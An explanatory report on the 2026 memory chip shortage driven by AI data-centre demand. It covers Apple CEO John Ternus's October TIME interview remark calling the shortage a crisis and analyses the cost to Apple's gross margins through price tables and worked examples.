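# Apple CEO John Ternus on the memory chip shortage, October 2026

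## What is the memory chip shortage, and why does it reach Apple?

Memory chips hold the data that phones, computers and servers are working on, and the files they keep. Since autumn 2025, manufacturers have had more orders for these chips than they can fill, chiefly because firms building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) buy so many. By late 2026, the price that large buyers pay for ordinary working memory had risen roughly fivefold. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, links AI demand for one specialised kind of memory to shortages across industries.

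John Ternus, formerly Apple's head of hardware engineering, succeeded Tim Cook as chief executive on 1 September 2026. Cook is now executive chairman. Ternus called the memory chip shortage a crisis in an interview that TIME published that October.

### DRAM, flash and high-bandwidth memory

Almost every computing device needs two kinds of memory. DRAM is fast working memory that holds whatever the processor is using at the moment, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower but keeps its contents without power, so it stores photos, files and apps. In a laptop advertised with 16 gigabytes of memory and 512 gigabytes of storage, the memory is DRAM and the storage is NAND flash.

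DRAM comes in several forms. Phones use a low-power form called LPDDR. Laptops use either LPDDR or standard chips, which come in an older generation, DDR4, and a newer one, DDR5. Ordinary servers also use standard chips, mounted on plug-in boards called RDIMMs. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking DRAM chips. They place the stack right beside the processor so that data moves between the two very fast.

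AI servers use high-capacity RDIMMs and LPDDR5X as well as HBM, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), which draws on figures from TrendForce, the Taiwanese market researcher behind most published memory prices. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) lists LPDDR5X and the older LPDDR4X as the standard smartphone DRAM. Phone makers therefore compete with data centres both for factory capacity and for the same type of chip.

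### How AI orders drain the supply of ordinary memory

The demand comes from big cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. At first their AI spending went mostly to AI servers, but late in 2025 it spread to general-purpose servers, which do much of the work of running trained AI models for users and need RDIMMs of every size. According to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), the extra orders for these servers drove the sharp rise in ordinary DRAM prices at the end of that year.

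Factories can fill only so many of these orders, because memory chips are cut from wafers, thin discs of silicon, and a factory can process a limited number of wafers each month. A Micron executive has said that a gigabyte of HBM uses up roughly three times as much of a factory's wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, because makers also have to stack the chips and bond them together. This figure is best treated as rough, since it comes secondhand through the trade site Network World and Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*.

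A given number of gigabytes takes three times as many wafers to make as HBM than as ordinary DRAM, but each wafer moved to HBM takes only one wafer away from phones and PCs. Rojas is therefore wrong to conclude that moving capacity to AI memory takes three times that capacity away from them. Suppose a wafer would yield 300 gigabytes as ordinary DRAM (an invented number, for easy arithmetic) or 100 as HBM. If it is moved to HBM, phone and PC makers lose 300 gigabytes and data centres gain 100, so the total supply falls by 200. Deutsche Bank analysts quoted by Oreskovic (2026) in *Even Apple supply chain maestro Tim Cook couldn’t dodge the memory chip*, a report for Fortune, described memory production as turning into "a zero-sum game". The result is slightly worse than zero-sum, because phone and PC makers lose more gigabytes than data centres gain.

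For part of 2026, HBM was not more profitable for the makers than conventional DRAM, although higher profits are the usual explanation for why they go along with this. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) forecast that DDR5 would be more profitable in 2026 than HBM3e, then the main generation of HBM. By May, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), margins on conventional DRAM had temporarily passed those on HBM. Prices for the two kinds change at different speeds. Micron, for instance, had committed its whole 2026 output of HBM under fixed-price contracts, as Rojas notes, while buyers and makers of conventional DRAM renegotiate every month or quarter. Falling HBM prices even held back the average price at SK Hynix, which sells the largest proportion of HBM among the big makers, early in the year, according to *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives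 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) from DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory price service.

Phones and laptops are short of memory partly because of HBM and partly because of ordinary server DRAM. DRAMeXchange found that the three big makers were steering production towards server customers, who paid higher prices and brought higher margins, and that any extra output went first to high-capacity modules for AI servers. That left less for PC and smartphone companies. South Korean makers will probably produce at least 20% less PC DRAM in 2027 than in 2026, according to a forecast in Eastmoney's *10月DRAM价格再创新高* (2026), a Chinese report on October's prices.

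Flash storage has also become scarce, though HBM is not the cause. Makers have been moving NAND capacity into drives for data centres, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026). TrendForce expects demand for those drives, measured in bits, to grow by more than 80% in 2026, and most of the additional supply already has a buyer, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Some PC brands have responded by fitting smaller drives in their mainstream models.

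### Why supply responds so slowly

Three companies make most of the world's DRAM, and together they took about 87% of industry revenue in the third quarter of 2026. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix had 37.8% and 28.7%, and the American company Micron had 20.6%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). China's CXMT had most of the remainder in the previous quarter. A few Taiwanese firms, including Nanya and Winbond, sell older types of chip and have grown fast by serving customers the big three no longer have the capacity to supply. They are still small, with Nanya's third-quarter revenue at about $4.2 billion, compared with Samsung's $72.8 billion.

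Oreskovic reports that a new chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build and bring into use. Most announced projects will produce nothing until at least 2027. In the meantime, makers can get more memory from each wafer by moving to a finer manufacturing process. DRAMeXchange expected this to supply most of the growth in 2026, with the number of wafers processed rising only slightly.

Chipmakers also have reason to be wary of building too much capacity, because memory prices can fall quickly. In November 2024 the average contract price of a standard PC memory chip fell by a fifth in one month, to $1.35, according to Asia Business Daily's *November DRAM and NAND Prices Fall Most Sharply This Year*. Howell lists future overcapacity among the risks of the current boom.

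As a result, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Those figures imply that the average price of a given amount of DRAM, including HBM, was about four and a half times what it had been a year earlier.

### What has happened to contract prices

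Large buyers usually agree a contract price for memory with the maker for a month or a quarter, rather than paying the day's market price. The table below gives TrendForce's estimates of changes in contract prices for conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM. The third column shows the compounded price, with the third quarter of 2025 set at 1.

| Quarter | Change on the quarter before | Level (3rd quarter 2025 = 1) | Kind of figure | Source |
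|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th, 2025 | up 45–50% | 1.5 | outcome | TrendForce |
| 1st, 2026 | up 93–98% | 2.8–3.0 | outcome | DRAMeXchange |
| 2nd, 2026 | up 58–63% | 4.4–4.8 | forecast | DRAMeXchange |
| 3rd, 2026 | up 13–18% | 5.0–5.7 | estimate | Evertiq |
| 4th, 2026 | up 10–15% | 5.5–6.6 | forecast | Evertiq |

The forecast for the second quarter looks about right. Industry revenue rose 59.5% while shipments grew only modestly, so nearly all of the increase must have come from higher prices.

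TrendForce's earlier forecasts were much too low. For the last quarter of 2025, it first expected prices to rise 8–13%, then 18–23%, and then 25–30%. *Soaring Prices for Legacy DRAM* (Jang, 2025) reported that revision on 1 November. Prices actually rose 45–50%. For the first quarter of 2026, the forecast began at 55–60% and ended above 90%. The forecast for the last quarter of 2026 was 10–15% at the start of October and was unchanged on 1 December, which is some evidence that the most volatile phase is over. Prices are still rising, though, from a very high base.

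An eight-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs that cost $1.35 in November 2024 rose to $6.30 in September 2025 and $7.00 that October, according to DRAMeXchange figures reported by Jang. Eastmoney reported that the chip cost $26 in September 2026 and $27.50 in October. Its price has probably risen more than memory prices in general since 2024, because makers were cutting DDR4 production to make room for DDR5 and customers hoarded what was left. A newer DDR5 chip sold in bulk for about $52 in October 2026, more than double its price at the end of 2025, according to Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026).

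Buyers are showing signs of strain. The price of the PC memory chip hit another record in November, its eighth monthly rise in a row, but the rises were getting smaller because PC sales were weak, according to the South Korean outlet Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026). The price of the flash chip used in memory cards and USB sticks fell for the first time in 23 months. The fall came from customers switching to other kinds of flash because this one was too expensive or they could not get enough of it, not from a glut.

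### Why Apple's size does not protect it

Apple buys enormous quantities of memory, which in most years helps it negotiate lower prices. A memory maker has to keep an expensive fab busy, so it will give a small discount to a customer who takes a large and predictable share of the output. In the current shortage, the fab is full anyway and other buyers will pay more for the same wafers, so the maker can lose a large order without losing revenue.

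The cloud companies' budgets explain much of this. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that their total capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027, and that DRAM and NAND flash will account for 47% of it in the first year and 68% in the second. These estimates imply that the cloud companies' spending on memory will more than double again in 2027. Part of that increase comes from higher chip prices, which these buyers have so far been prepared to pay.

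Other buyers then have to match them. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) reported that cloud companies were relatively relaxed about cost and that buyers in other industries raised their own offers to secure supply. DRAMeXchange described the same pattern in the spring of 2026. A phone company cannot keep raising its offers for long, because it has to recover the money from shoppers. "At some point you price yourself out of the market," the analyst Holger Mueller told Oreskovic about consumer electronics firms in general.

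The cloud companies have also protected themselves from the prices they helped push up. *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (DRAMeXchange, 2026) reports that several American cloud companies have multi-year supply agreements that limit how much a memory maker can raise its prices to them. Evertiq, citing TrendForce's figures, reported that such caps covered nearly half of purchase volumes by the fourth quarter of 2026. After signing these agreements, the cloud companies ordered additional RDIMMs, which was the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter, and buyers without a cap pay the full increase.

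Apple's size still helps. Rojas points out that the smallest device makers have the thinnest margins and suffer most. But Apple no longer competes for memory mainly with other phone and laptop companies. In June 2026 it raised the prices of Macs and iPads, which Oreskovic took as a sign that even its buying power and reputation for managing suppliers had not been enough.

Weaker phone sales don't loosen the market much either. In July TrendForce expected smartphone companies to raise their retail prices, sell fewer handsets and order less low-power DRAM as a result, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). TrendForce still expected the contract price of that memory to rise, because memory makers were continuing to give AI customers priority for their capacity.

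## What did Ternus say, and where did he say it?

According to South Korean press reports, Ternus told TIME that the constraints on memory were an "absolute crisis" and that Apple had to keep every option on the table. He was answering a question from reporter Andrew R. Chow for a profile that was mostly about the iPhone Duo, Apple's first foldable phone. TIME put Ternus on the cover of its Best Inventions of 2026 issue because the list included the phone.

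### The occasion

TIME's *John Ternus Is Engineering a New Era for Apple* (2026) appeared online on 15 October at 11:29 UTC and is also the iPhone Duo's entry in the list of inventions. The printed issue was due on 26 October, according to MacRumors' *Apple CEO John Ternus Featured on TIME Magazine Cover* (2026). EconoTimes' *TIME Puts Apple CEO John Ternus on Cover, Lists iPhone Duo* (2026) reported that TIME chose 300 inventions and 100 special mentions that year, and that the Ternus interview was the centrepiece of the issue.

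The profile was launch publicity for Apple. Pre-orders for the Duo opened the day after it came out, according to iMagazine's *John Ternus na okładce magazynu TIME* (2026), a Polish summary of the interview. The $1,999 phone was due in shops a week later. The profile also included comments from Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, and Richard Dinh, a vice president of product design.

Ternus probably spoke some weeks before the article appeared. *John Ternus e l'iPhone Duo sulla copertina e nell'intervista di TIME* (Notarianni, 2026) reports that one conversation took place at Apple's Fifth Avenue store in New York. According to a photo caption in *애플 CEO “메모리 위기”…중국산 사용 가능성 열어둬* (NewsTomato, 2026), Ternus was at that store on 18 September to present the iPhone 18 Pro, so part of the interview may date from then. The profile also describes his first weeks as chief executive, which puts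 the remark on memory in September or the first half of October.

### The wording, and the phrase "serious crisis"

On 16 October, the South Korean outlet NewsTomato quoted Ternus directly. Translated into English, the quote describes the memory constraints as "an absolute crisis" and then reads "our fundamental thinking is that all options must be on the table". Earlier that day, 김 (2026), in *"메모리 공급난은 절대적 위기"···애플, 중국산 반도체 꺼내 들까*, a report for the South Korean site Newsway, gave the second sentence in almost identical Korean. Separate translations would rarely match so closely, so both reports probably drew on a single translation, perhaps from a news agency, and shouldn't be counted as independent evidence of the wording.

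*애플 터너스 "메모리 공급난은 위기…모든 선택지 검토"* (박, 2026), published by the South Korean site iNews24, contains a separate translation. In it, Ternus calls the supply constraints "clearly a crisis" and says Apple's "basic position" is that it must consider every option.

These quotes are Korean translations of an English speaker, so we can't determine his exact words from them. Ternus may have said "absolutely a crisis", which would account for both "absolute crisis" and "clearly a crisis". That would mean only that "crisis" is the right word, whereas "an absolute crisis" would mean an extreme one. The phrase about a table in the NewsTomato version looks like a literal translation of the English idiom, so he very likely said "on the table".

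Some English coverage uses the phrase "serious crisis", which is a paraphrase. It comes from the headline of *Apple CEO John Ternus calls shortage of memory chips a “serious crisis”* (Kitson, 2026), which the Irish site TechCentral.ie published on 20 October. The headline puts the phrase in quotation marks, as if Ternus had used it, but the article, which credits the news outlet Business AM, doesn't quote him saying it. It reports in indirect speech that he described the scarcity as a "genuine crisis". The headline writer probably changed the adjective and added the quotation marks to show that the opinion was Ternus's and not the site's.

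김 had used the same adjective in Korean four days earlier, opening with a report, without quotation marks, that Ternus saw the shortage as a serious crisis. The next paragraph quoted him as saying "absolute crisis". There is no sign that TechCentral.ie took the phrase from 김. "Serious" is the most natural adjective to use with "crisis", and two writers could easily have chosen it independently.

| Report | Wording, in English | Form |
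|---|---|---|
| 김, 16 October | "absolute crisis" | quotation, translated |
| 김, 16 October | "serious crisis" | reporter's paraphrase |
| 박, 16 October | "clearly a crisis" | quotation, translated |
| NewsTomato, 16 October | "absolute crisis" | quotation, translated |
| Kitson, 20 October | "genuine crisis" | paraphrase in the text |
| Kitson, 20 October | "serious crisis" | headline, in quotation marks |

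The safest short account is that Ternus emphatically called the memory shortage a crisis. "Serious" should not go in quotation marks under his name.

### The question he was answering

Only *팀 쿡 퇴임 앞두고 '中 메모리' 시험대…애플, 21일 답변해야* (박, 2026) reports the question Ternus was answering. It says he was responding to national security concerns in Congress about Apple's tests of Chinese memory, and that Apple had been testing DRAM from CXMT in iPhones and MacBooks. *Apple faces pushback over plans to buy Chinese memory chips* (Mendes, 2026) reported that in July senators from both parties had pressed Apple to promise by 21 August not to use Chinese memory. NewsTomato, 김 and Kitson all place Ternus's remark beside the dispute over Chinese chips, which is consistent with 박's account.

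Ternus used the word "crisis" in reply to Chow's question about Congress. He was justifying Apple's freedom to choose where it buys memory rather than assessing the company's position. He argued that memory is so short that Apple should not have to rule out any supplier in advance.

A chief executive making that case has a reason to describe the shortage in strong terms, because the worse it looks, the harder it is for politicians to stand in the way. His description may still be accurate, but the rise in contract prices is much better evidence of the shortage's severity than the word he chose.

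The senators objected on security grounds, but in the sentences that the Korean reports quote, Ternus replied about supply. His reply works only if Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron cannot sell Apple enough memory. The senators had apparently thought of this, because their letter asked whether Apple had requested extra chips from American and allied makers, according to 박's August report. None of the press accounts of the interview includes an answer from Ternus on that point.

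"All options" is vaguer than some of the coverage suggested. Ternus named no company or country in the quoted sentences. It is reasonable to conclude that Chinese memory was among the options, because he was asked about it and could have ended the argument by promising not to buy any. NewsTomato and 김 both present this as an interpretation. TechCentral.ie went further, stating under its headline that Apple was seeking Chinese chips to resolve the shortage. Kitson described the company as "exploring every possible avenue", although Ternus's statement was about what Apple should be free to consider, not what it was already doing.

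Ternus may have had Apple's existing suppliers in mind as well as Congress. A buyer that talks openly about an alternative supplier can usually bargain harder with its current ones. But in the autumn of 2026 the three big makers couldn't fill the orders they had, so the threat of losing some of Apple's business probably gave Apple little leverage.

### His meetings with the Trump administration

Ternus told Chow that he had met Trump administration officials to make sure the two sides were solving problems together, according to NewsTomato. The outlet treats those meetings as talks about memory, which is plausible because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in August that American companies should not be using Chinese memory.

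Kitson's article instead places the meetings on "the political front", several paragraphs after memory, and says their purpose is to keep relations with the administration cooperative. Apple has plenty of other business with Washington, so the remark does not show that memory was on the agenda. Neither account names the officials or gives a date or a result.

Ternus said Tim Cook was also helping wherever he could, and that Cook had excellent connections and loved Apple. Cook's main task as executive chairman is to work with policymakers around the world, according to iMagazine.

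### What else he talked about

Ternus's most widely repeated remark was that other companies' earlier foldable phones had felt "kind of cheap and crappy", by which he seems to have meant their build quality rather than their price. He had long been thinking about such devices. *Interview mit der TIME* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) recounts that he and five other engineers applied for a patent on foldable electronics in 2011 because they expected OLED screens to become flexible eventually.

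Dinh said that during the Duo's development, the team had a screen surface material close to what competitors used. It was imperfect but possibly good enough, and Dinh asked whether to keep it. Ternus replied that he would know when it was right, according to iMagazine, and the team kept working until it had a custom polymer.

Chow also asked why Apple had based its new version of the Siri assistant on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Ternus said that Apple does not try to make every part of a product itself. It concentrates on the parts where it can offer something really different, which for Siri means using what is already on a person's phone. Apple's approach to memory looks much the same, although Ternus does not make the comparison in any of the reports. The company buys its memory chips from specialist makers, which normally works well but leaves it exposed when those makers run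 short.

On the future of the iPhone, Ternus argued that people will still need physical objects to talk to each other, take pictures and look at photographs of the people they love. In Notarianni's summary of the argument, even if other companies build far more advanced AI, they will need devices to reach their users.

He also promised stronger tools for parents to manage how their children use Apple devices, according to 박.

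### How the press reported the interview

Memory was a minor item in the first English-language coverage. *Apple CEO John Ternus Calls Rival Foldable Phones 'Cheap and Crappy'* (Quintet, 2026) led with the insult. *Apple SVP Greg Joswiak* (Christoffel, 2026) highlighted Joswiak's comment that Apple did not feel threatened by OpenAI's plans to make hardware. The opening summary of *John Ternus Details iPhone Duo Development and Apple's AI Strategy* (Levytam, 2026) mentions "growing pressure on memory supplies" only after the Duo's screen and the choice of Gemini. Schwarzenbach, writing in German the next day, did not mention memory.

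Memory was the main story in South Korea. 김's report went online within 13 hours of TIME's article, and all three Korean reports had memory in the headline. The interest was probably because anything Apple bought from CXMT could be business that Samsung and SK Hynix did not get.

Ternus gave the TIME interview to promote a phone and discussed memory in answer to a question, though the Korean headlines could give the impression that he gave it to raise an alarm about memory. The English coverage was thin, but it is a poor guide to how much his answer mattered, since the sites that wrote first were mostly for people interested in Apple's products. When Ternus returned to the subject on Apple's earnings call in November, his remark became a headline in English as well, in TechRadar's *'What we're seeing with memory pricing right now is unprecedented'*.

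### What he did not give

None of the accounts attributes to Ternus any figure for what memory was costing Apple. The numbers in 박's article are the American price rises of June, which 박 credits to Reuters, and are not from the interview. The article also includes Cook's comment, made to the Wall Street Journal while he was still chief executive, that Apple had tried not to pass its memory costs on to customers and could not keep that up. Ternus had reason to be careful, because Apple was due to report its quarterly results on 2 November and executives seldom reveal costs to a magazine shortly before results.

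Ternus gave no date for the end of the shortage, and the accounts include no forecast from him of when prices might fall or supply might improve.

Ternus also did not announce a decision to buy from anyone. 김 interpreted "all options" to include CXMT, and reported that Apple was testing the company's chips. Testing chips does not commit Apple to buying them, and Ternus does not name a supplier, a quantity or a product that might use Chinese memory in any of the accounts. Any of these would have been bigger news than the word "crisis", and three Korean reporters writing about memory are unlikely to have left it out.

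## What is the shortage costing Apple?

Apple doesn't publish what it pays for memory, so outsiders infer the cost from its profit margins. Apple forecasts a gross margin of 45–46% for October to December 2026, compared with 48.2% in the same quarter of 2025. The difference is roughly $3.5–5 billion on the revenue it expects. More expensive memory is probably the main cause, but the new version of Siri also costs money to run. Apple's higher product prices have also offset part of the memory cost, so the drop in margin doesn't show all of it.

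Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of the goods and services sold, but not research, marketing or administration. Apple reports it for the whole company, for products (hardware) and for services such as iCloud and the App Store. The products margin is the most useful here because the memory goes into the hardware.

### Cook's warnings

In January 2026 Cook told analysts that memory had minimally affected the quarter just ended and that he expected more pressure in the next one, according to MarketBeat's *Apple Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Apple had just reported its best quarter ever, with revenue of $143.8 billion. Its gross margin was 48.2%, and it forecast 48–49% for January to March, according to Alpha Spread's *Q1-2026 Earnings Call*. Forecasting a stable or slightly higher margin was confident, because contract prices for DRAM had already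 risen by almost half in three months.

Apple beat expectations for January to March. Revenue was $111.2 billion, according to TechInsights' *Apple Q1 2026* (2026), and the gross margin rose to 49.3%. Cook nevertheless gave a stronger warning in April, saying memory would cost Apple significantly more in the months ahead.

The products margin had already dropped, from about 41% to 38.7%. The company's total margin rose anyway because services, which have a margin of about 77%, made up a larger share of revenue after the holiday rush for iPhones. Part of the drop in the products margin is probably seasonal too, rather than caused by the memory shortage. The figures for January to March are derived from comparisons that Kevan Parekh, Apple's chief financial officer, made on the next earnings call, which *One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026) transcribes in full.

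That call, on 30 July, was Cook's last as chief executive. Explaining why Apple had raised Mac and iPad prices in June, he said the company was in "a 100-year flood on the memory pricing" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*). A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The comparison presents the shortage as rare bad luck that will eventually pass. It is also convenient for an executive explaining a cost problem, because it implies that management is not to blame.

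Cook added that it would help if DRAM had more than three main suppliers, and that Apple was "evaluating all options". When Ternus told TIME in October that every option had to stay on the table, he was restating Apple's position.

Tariff refunds made the figures that day look better than Cook's description of them. Revenue was $109.4 billion and gross margin was 50.1%, the highest of the year, but Apple (2026) disclosed in its results release that the refunds had added about two percentage points to the margin. Without them, it would have been about 48%, which Parekh said was the midpoint of Apple's forecast. The refunds raised the products margin by over 2.5 points, from about 37.5% to the reported 40.1%.

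For July to September, Apple forecast a margin of 47–48%, including about another percentage point from refunds. In August, Shrivastava (2026) concluded in *Apple postQ*, an analysis for S&P Global, that memory costs were about to put pressure on Apple's margins. Excluding the refunds, margins had already been under that pressure for at least a quarter.

### How a rise in memory prices reaches the accounts

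The arithmetic is easier to follow for a single phone. The figures in this example are invented and are not estimates for an iPhone.

A phone sells for $1,000 and has direct costs of $500, including $50 for memory. The maker earns $500 on each phone, a gross margin of 50%. If the price of memory quadruples, the memory costs $200 and the phone's direct costs rise to $650.

| Case | Price | Direct costs | Gross profit | Gross margin |
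|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | $1,000 | $500 | $500 | 50% |
| Memory quadruples, price unchanged | $1,000 | $650 | $350 | 35% |
| Price rises enough to restore the profit in dollars | $1,150 | $650 | $500 | 43% |
| Price rises enough to restore the margin | $1,300 | $650 | $650 | 50% |

Memory was only a tenth of the phone's costs, but its price increase has cut the margin by 15 points. If the maker raises the phone's price by $150, it covers the extra cost and earns the same $500 as before. Its margin is still lower, because $500 is a smaller share of $1,150 than of $1,000. To get back to a 50% margin, it has to charge $1,300. It then earns more on each phone than it did before the shortage, provided customers keep buying.

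A company that raises its prices by exactly as much as its memory costs rise makes the same profit on each device but reports a lower margin. Investors who watch the percentage may conclude that it has absorbed a loss.

A company normally records the cost of a part when it sells the product that contains it, not when it buys the part. Apple entered the shortage with memory and finished devices obtained at lower prices. Accountants and analysts call such stock carry-in inventory.

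Suppose half the phones the maker sells in one quarter contain memory bought at $50 and half contain memory bought at $200. The average is $125, so direct costs are $575 and the margin at the old price of $1,000 is 42.5%. By the next quarter the $50 memory has run out, and the margin falls to 35% even if memory prices haven't changed.

Apple's results fit this pattern. By the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for conventional DRAM were almost three times their level of the previous summer, yet Apple reported a margin above its own forecast. It may also have had supply contracts that fixed prices for longer than a quarter, which would also delay the effect.

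In the autumn, Apple was still benefiting from memory it had bought at lower prices. Cailian Press's *苹果财报会实录* (2026), a Chinese summary and translation of the November earnings call, lists this inventory among three things offsetting memory costs, along with lower prices for some other components and Apple's own price rises. It adds that these would struggle to cover the whole increase over the long term. The inventory benefit is the most certain to fade, because Apple has to replace the cheaper memory at current prices.

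### The results of 2 November

Ternus led an earnings call for the first time on 2 November. Apple's revenue for July to September was $114.5 billion, up 12% on the year before. Its gross margin was 47.9%, with about one point again coming from tariff refunds, according to the company release quoted in *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026).

The newsletter post *AI: Apple’s Record Quarter as the Ternus Era Unfolds* (2026) calculates that services earned a margin of about 76%. That leaves a products margin of about 37%, or about 36% without the refunds.

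The table shows the four quarters. "About" marks a figure calculated from other published numbers. The margins for the last two quarters include refunds.

| Quarter | Revenue | Gross margin | Products margin | Forecast for the next quarter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $143.8 billion | 48.2% | about 41% | revenue up 13–16%, margin 48–49% | Alpha Spread |
| January–March 2026 | $111.2 billion | 49.3% | 38.7% | margin about 48% | TechInsights, Snell |
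| April–June 2026 | $109.4 billion | 50.1% | 40.1% | revenue up 9–11%, margin 47–48% | Snell |
| July–September 2026 | $114.5 billion | 47.9% | about 37% | revenue up 7–10%, margin 45–46% | Cailian Press |

Excluding refunds, Apple's products margin falls from about 41% to 38.7%, then to about 37.5% and about 36%, a drop of roughly five points in nine months. This drop is largely hidden in the company-wide figures.

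The damage is smaller in dollars. Multiplying revenue by margin gives a gross profit of about $54.8 billion in each of the last three quarters. Refunds contributed roughly $2.2 billion of that in April to June and $1.1 billion in July to September, so underlying profit slipped a little while revenue grew. Net income for July to September still rose 12% from a year earlier, to $30.7 billion.

Ternus called memory pricing "unprecedented" and said it had put pressure on Apple's prices (Herrera, 2026, *Apple’s new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over*, Fortune). He expected "even higher memory costs" in the holiday quarter and further increases after that. Kevan Parekh then gave the forecast of 45–46%. Apple's shares barely moved when the results came out but fell as much as 4% after the outlook, according to press reports that Michael Parekh cites.

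Apple's record gives good reason to trust the forecast. Its margin was above the predicted range in the first two quarters in the table, at the midpoint in the third (excluding refunds) and near the top in the fourth. Firms that forecast memory prices for the whole market were much less accurate over the same period. Apple has the advantage of knowing what it has already agreed to pay and how much old stock it has left.

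Ternus also said that Apple's purchase obligations for manufacturing had grown by $33 billion in three months. These are commitments to buy parts later, not costs Apple has already recorded, and they cover more than memory. They grow when prices rise, but also when Apple orders more parts or orders them further ahead. Snell (2026), in *He admit it!*, is therefore only partly right to call the increase "a lot of bill inflation" and blame the memory crisis.

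The size of the $33 billion increase suggests that much of it is early ordering. It equals more than 60% of Apple's direct costs for all the hardware it sold in July to September, which were about $52 billion, and higher memory prices alone would be unlikely to add that much in one quarter. Cailian Press links the increase to Apple building up supplies. If memory prices keep rising, the parts Apple has secured at today's prices will become its next carry-in inventory and hold down its costs in 2027. Apple could end up overpaying if prices fall, depending on how the contracts set the price.

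### How much of the holiday forecast is memory?

Apple's margin is expected to fall from 47.9% in July–September to between 45% and 46% in the holiday quarter. Part of that fall is because Apple will not have a tariff refund in the holiday quarter. Without refunds, the July–September margin was about 46.9%, so the real fall is one to two points, rather than two to three. Snell mentions the missing refund but still writes that the fall is "all due to memory prices".

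Apple said the lower margin reflected both memory costs and the cost of introducing Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, according to Herrera. Snell quotes Kevan Parekh's explanation of two ways the assistant affects Apple's accounts, but doesn't connect it to the forecast.

When a phone can't handle a Siri AI question alone, Apple's servers do the work. Apple counts the cost of those servers as a cost of services, which lowers the services margin. Apple also treats part of the price of each new device as payment for Siri AI, as it already does for Maps and iCloud, and records that part as revenue gradually over the device's life. If Apple deferred $10 on the hypothetical $1,000 phone, it would record $990 in revenue and the same $500 in costs at the time of sale, and the margin would dip from 50% to 49.5%. It would record the remaining $10 as revenue in later quarters.

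Memory very probably accounts for more of the pressure on Apple's margin than server costs do. One percentage point of margin in the holiday quarter is worth about $1.6 billion. Siri AI's server costs would have to reach that amount in three months, or about 5% of Apple's services revenue, to lower the margin by a full point. That seems high for an assistant that Apple released in September as a test version, in American English only, and that runs partly on the device. Cailian Press also names memory as the main cause.

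Apple's spending on AI research cannot explain a lower gross margin. Apple counts research and development as an operating expense, which is subtracted after gross margin, so it reduces only the profit that remains after that. Research and development cost $45.8 billion in fiscal 2026, up $11.2 billion, according to a MacRumors report that Tsai quotes.

The season also complicates the comparison, because Apple sells far more hardware than usual at the end of the year, and hardware earns about half the margin that services do. Services brought in 28% of revenue in July to September and, based on Apple's forecasts, would bring in about 21% in the holiday quarter. If products and services each kept their summer margins, excluding refunds, this shift alone would lower Apple's overall margin from about 47% to about 44%.

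Apple's forecast is higher than that, implying a products margin of roughly 37–38%. That is slightly better than in the summer, even though memory costs more. New iPhones and higher prices probably account for the improvement, so comparing the two quarters reveals little about how much memory is costing Apple.

The holiday quarter of 2025 is a much better comparison, because services were also about 21% of revenue then and, by Cook's account, the memory shortage had hardly begun to matter. Apple's gross margin was 48.2% that quarter, so the forecast implies a fall of 2.2 to 3.2 points. On expected revenue of about $154–158 billion, that is the $3.5–5 billion given at the start of this section.

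This is the cost after Apple's countermeasures. Customers are paying more for many of its devices, some other parts have become cheaper, and Apple still has some old memory in stock, so the extra amount it is paying memory makers must be larger, possibly by a lot. But Siri AI, not the shortage, accounts for some of the fall, and tariff costs may also differ between the two years.

Even so, Apple's forecast implies a gross profit of $69 billion to $73 billion for the 2026 holiday quarter, compared with about $69 billion a year earlier. Apple expects revenue to grow by 7–10%, but at the low end of the forecast its gross profit would not grow.

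### Memory's share of the cost of an iPhone

Apple doesn't publish a bill of materials, the total cost of the parts in one device, for any of its products. But its financial results put a limit on that cost for an average iPhone and give a rough idea of how much of it is memory.

TechInsights estimates that Apple shipped 61.5 million iPhones from January to March at an average wholesale price of $927. If Apple earned its overall hardware margin of 38.7% on those phones, each one had direct costs of about $570. The parts cost less, because direct costs also include assembly and shipping. The direct costs themselves were probably below $570, since iPhones probably earn a higher margin than Apple's hardware average.

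By TrendForce's estimates, contract prices for conventional DRAM then rose by about 85% between the first quarter and the third. The next table shows how an increase of that size would affect the $927 phone, depending on memory's original share of its cost. The assumptions are that Apple paid the full increase immediately, flash storage prices rose as fast as DRAM prices, and the phone's price stayed the same.

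| Memory's share of direct costs | Memory cost at the start | Added cost | Effect on gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $29 | $24 | down 2.6 points |
| 10% | $57 | $48 | down 5.2 points |
| 15% | $86 | $73 | down 7.8 points |

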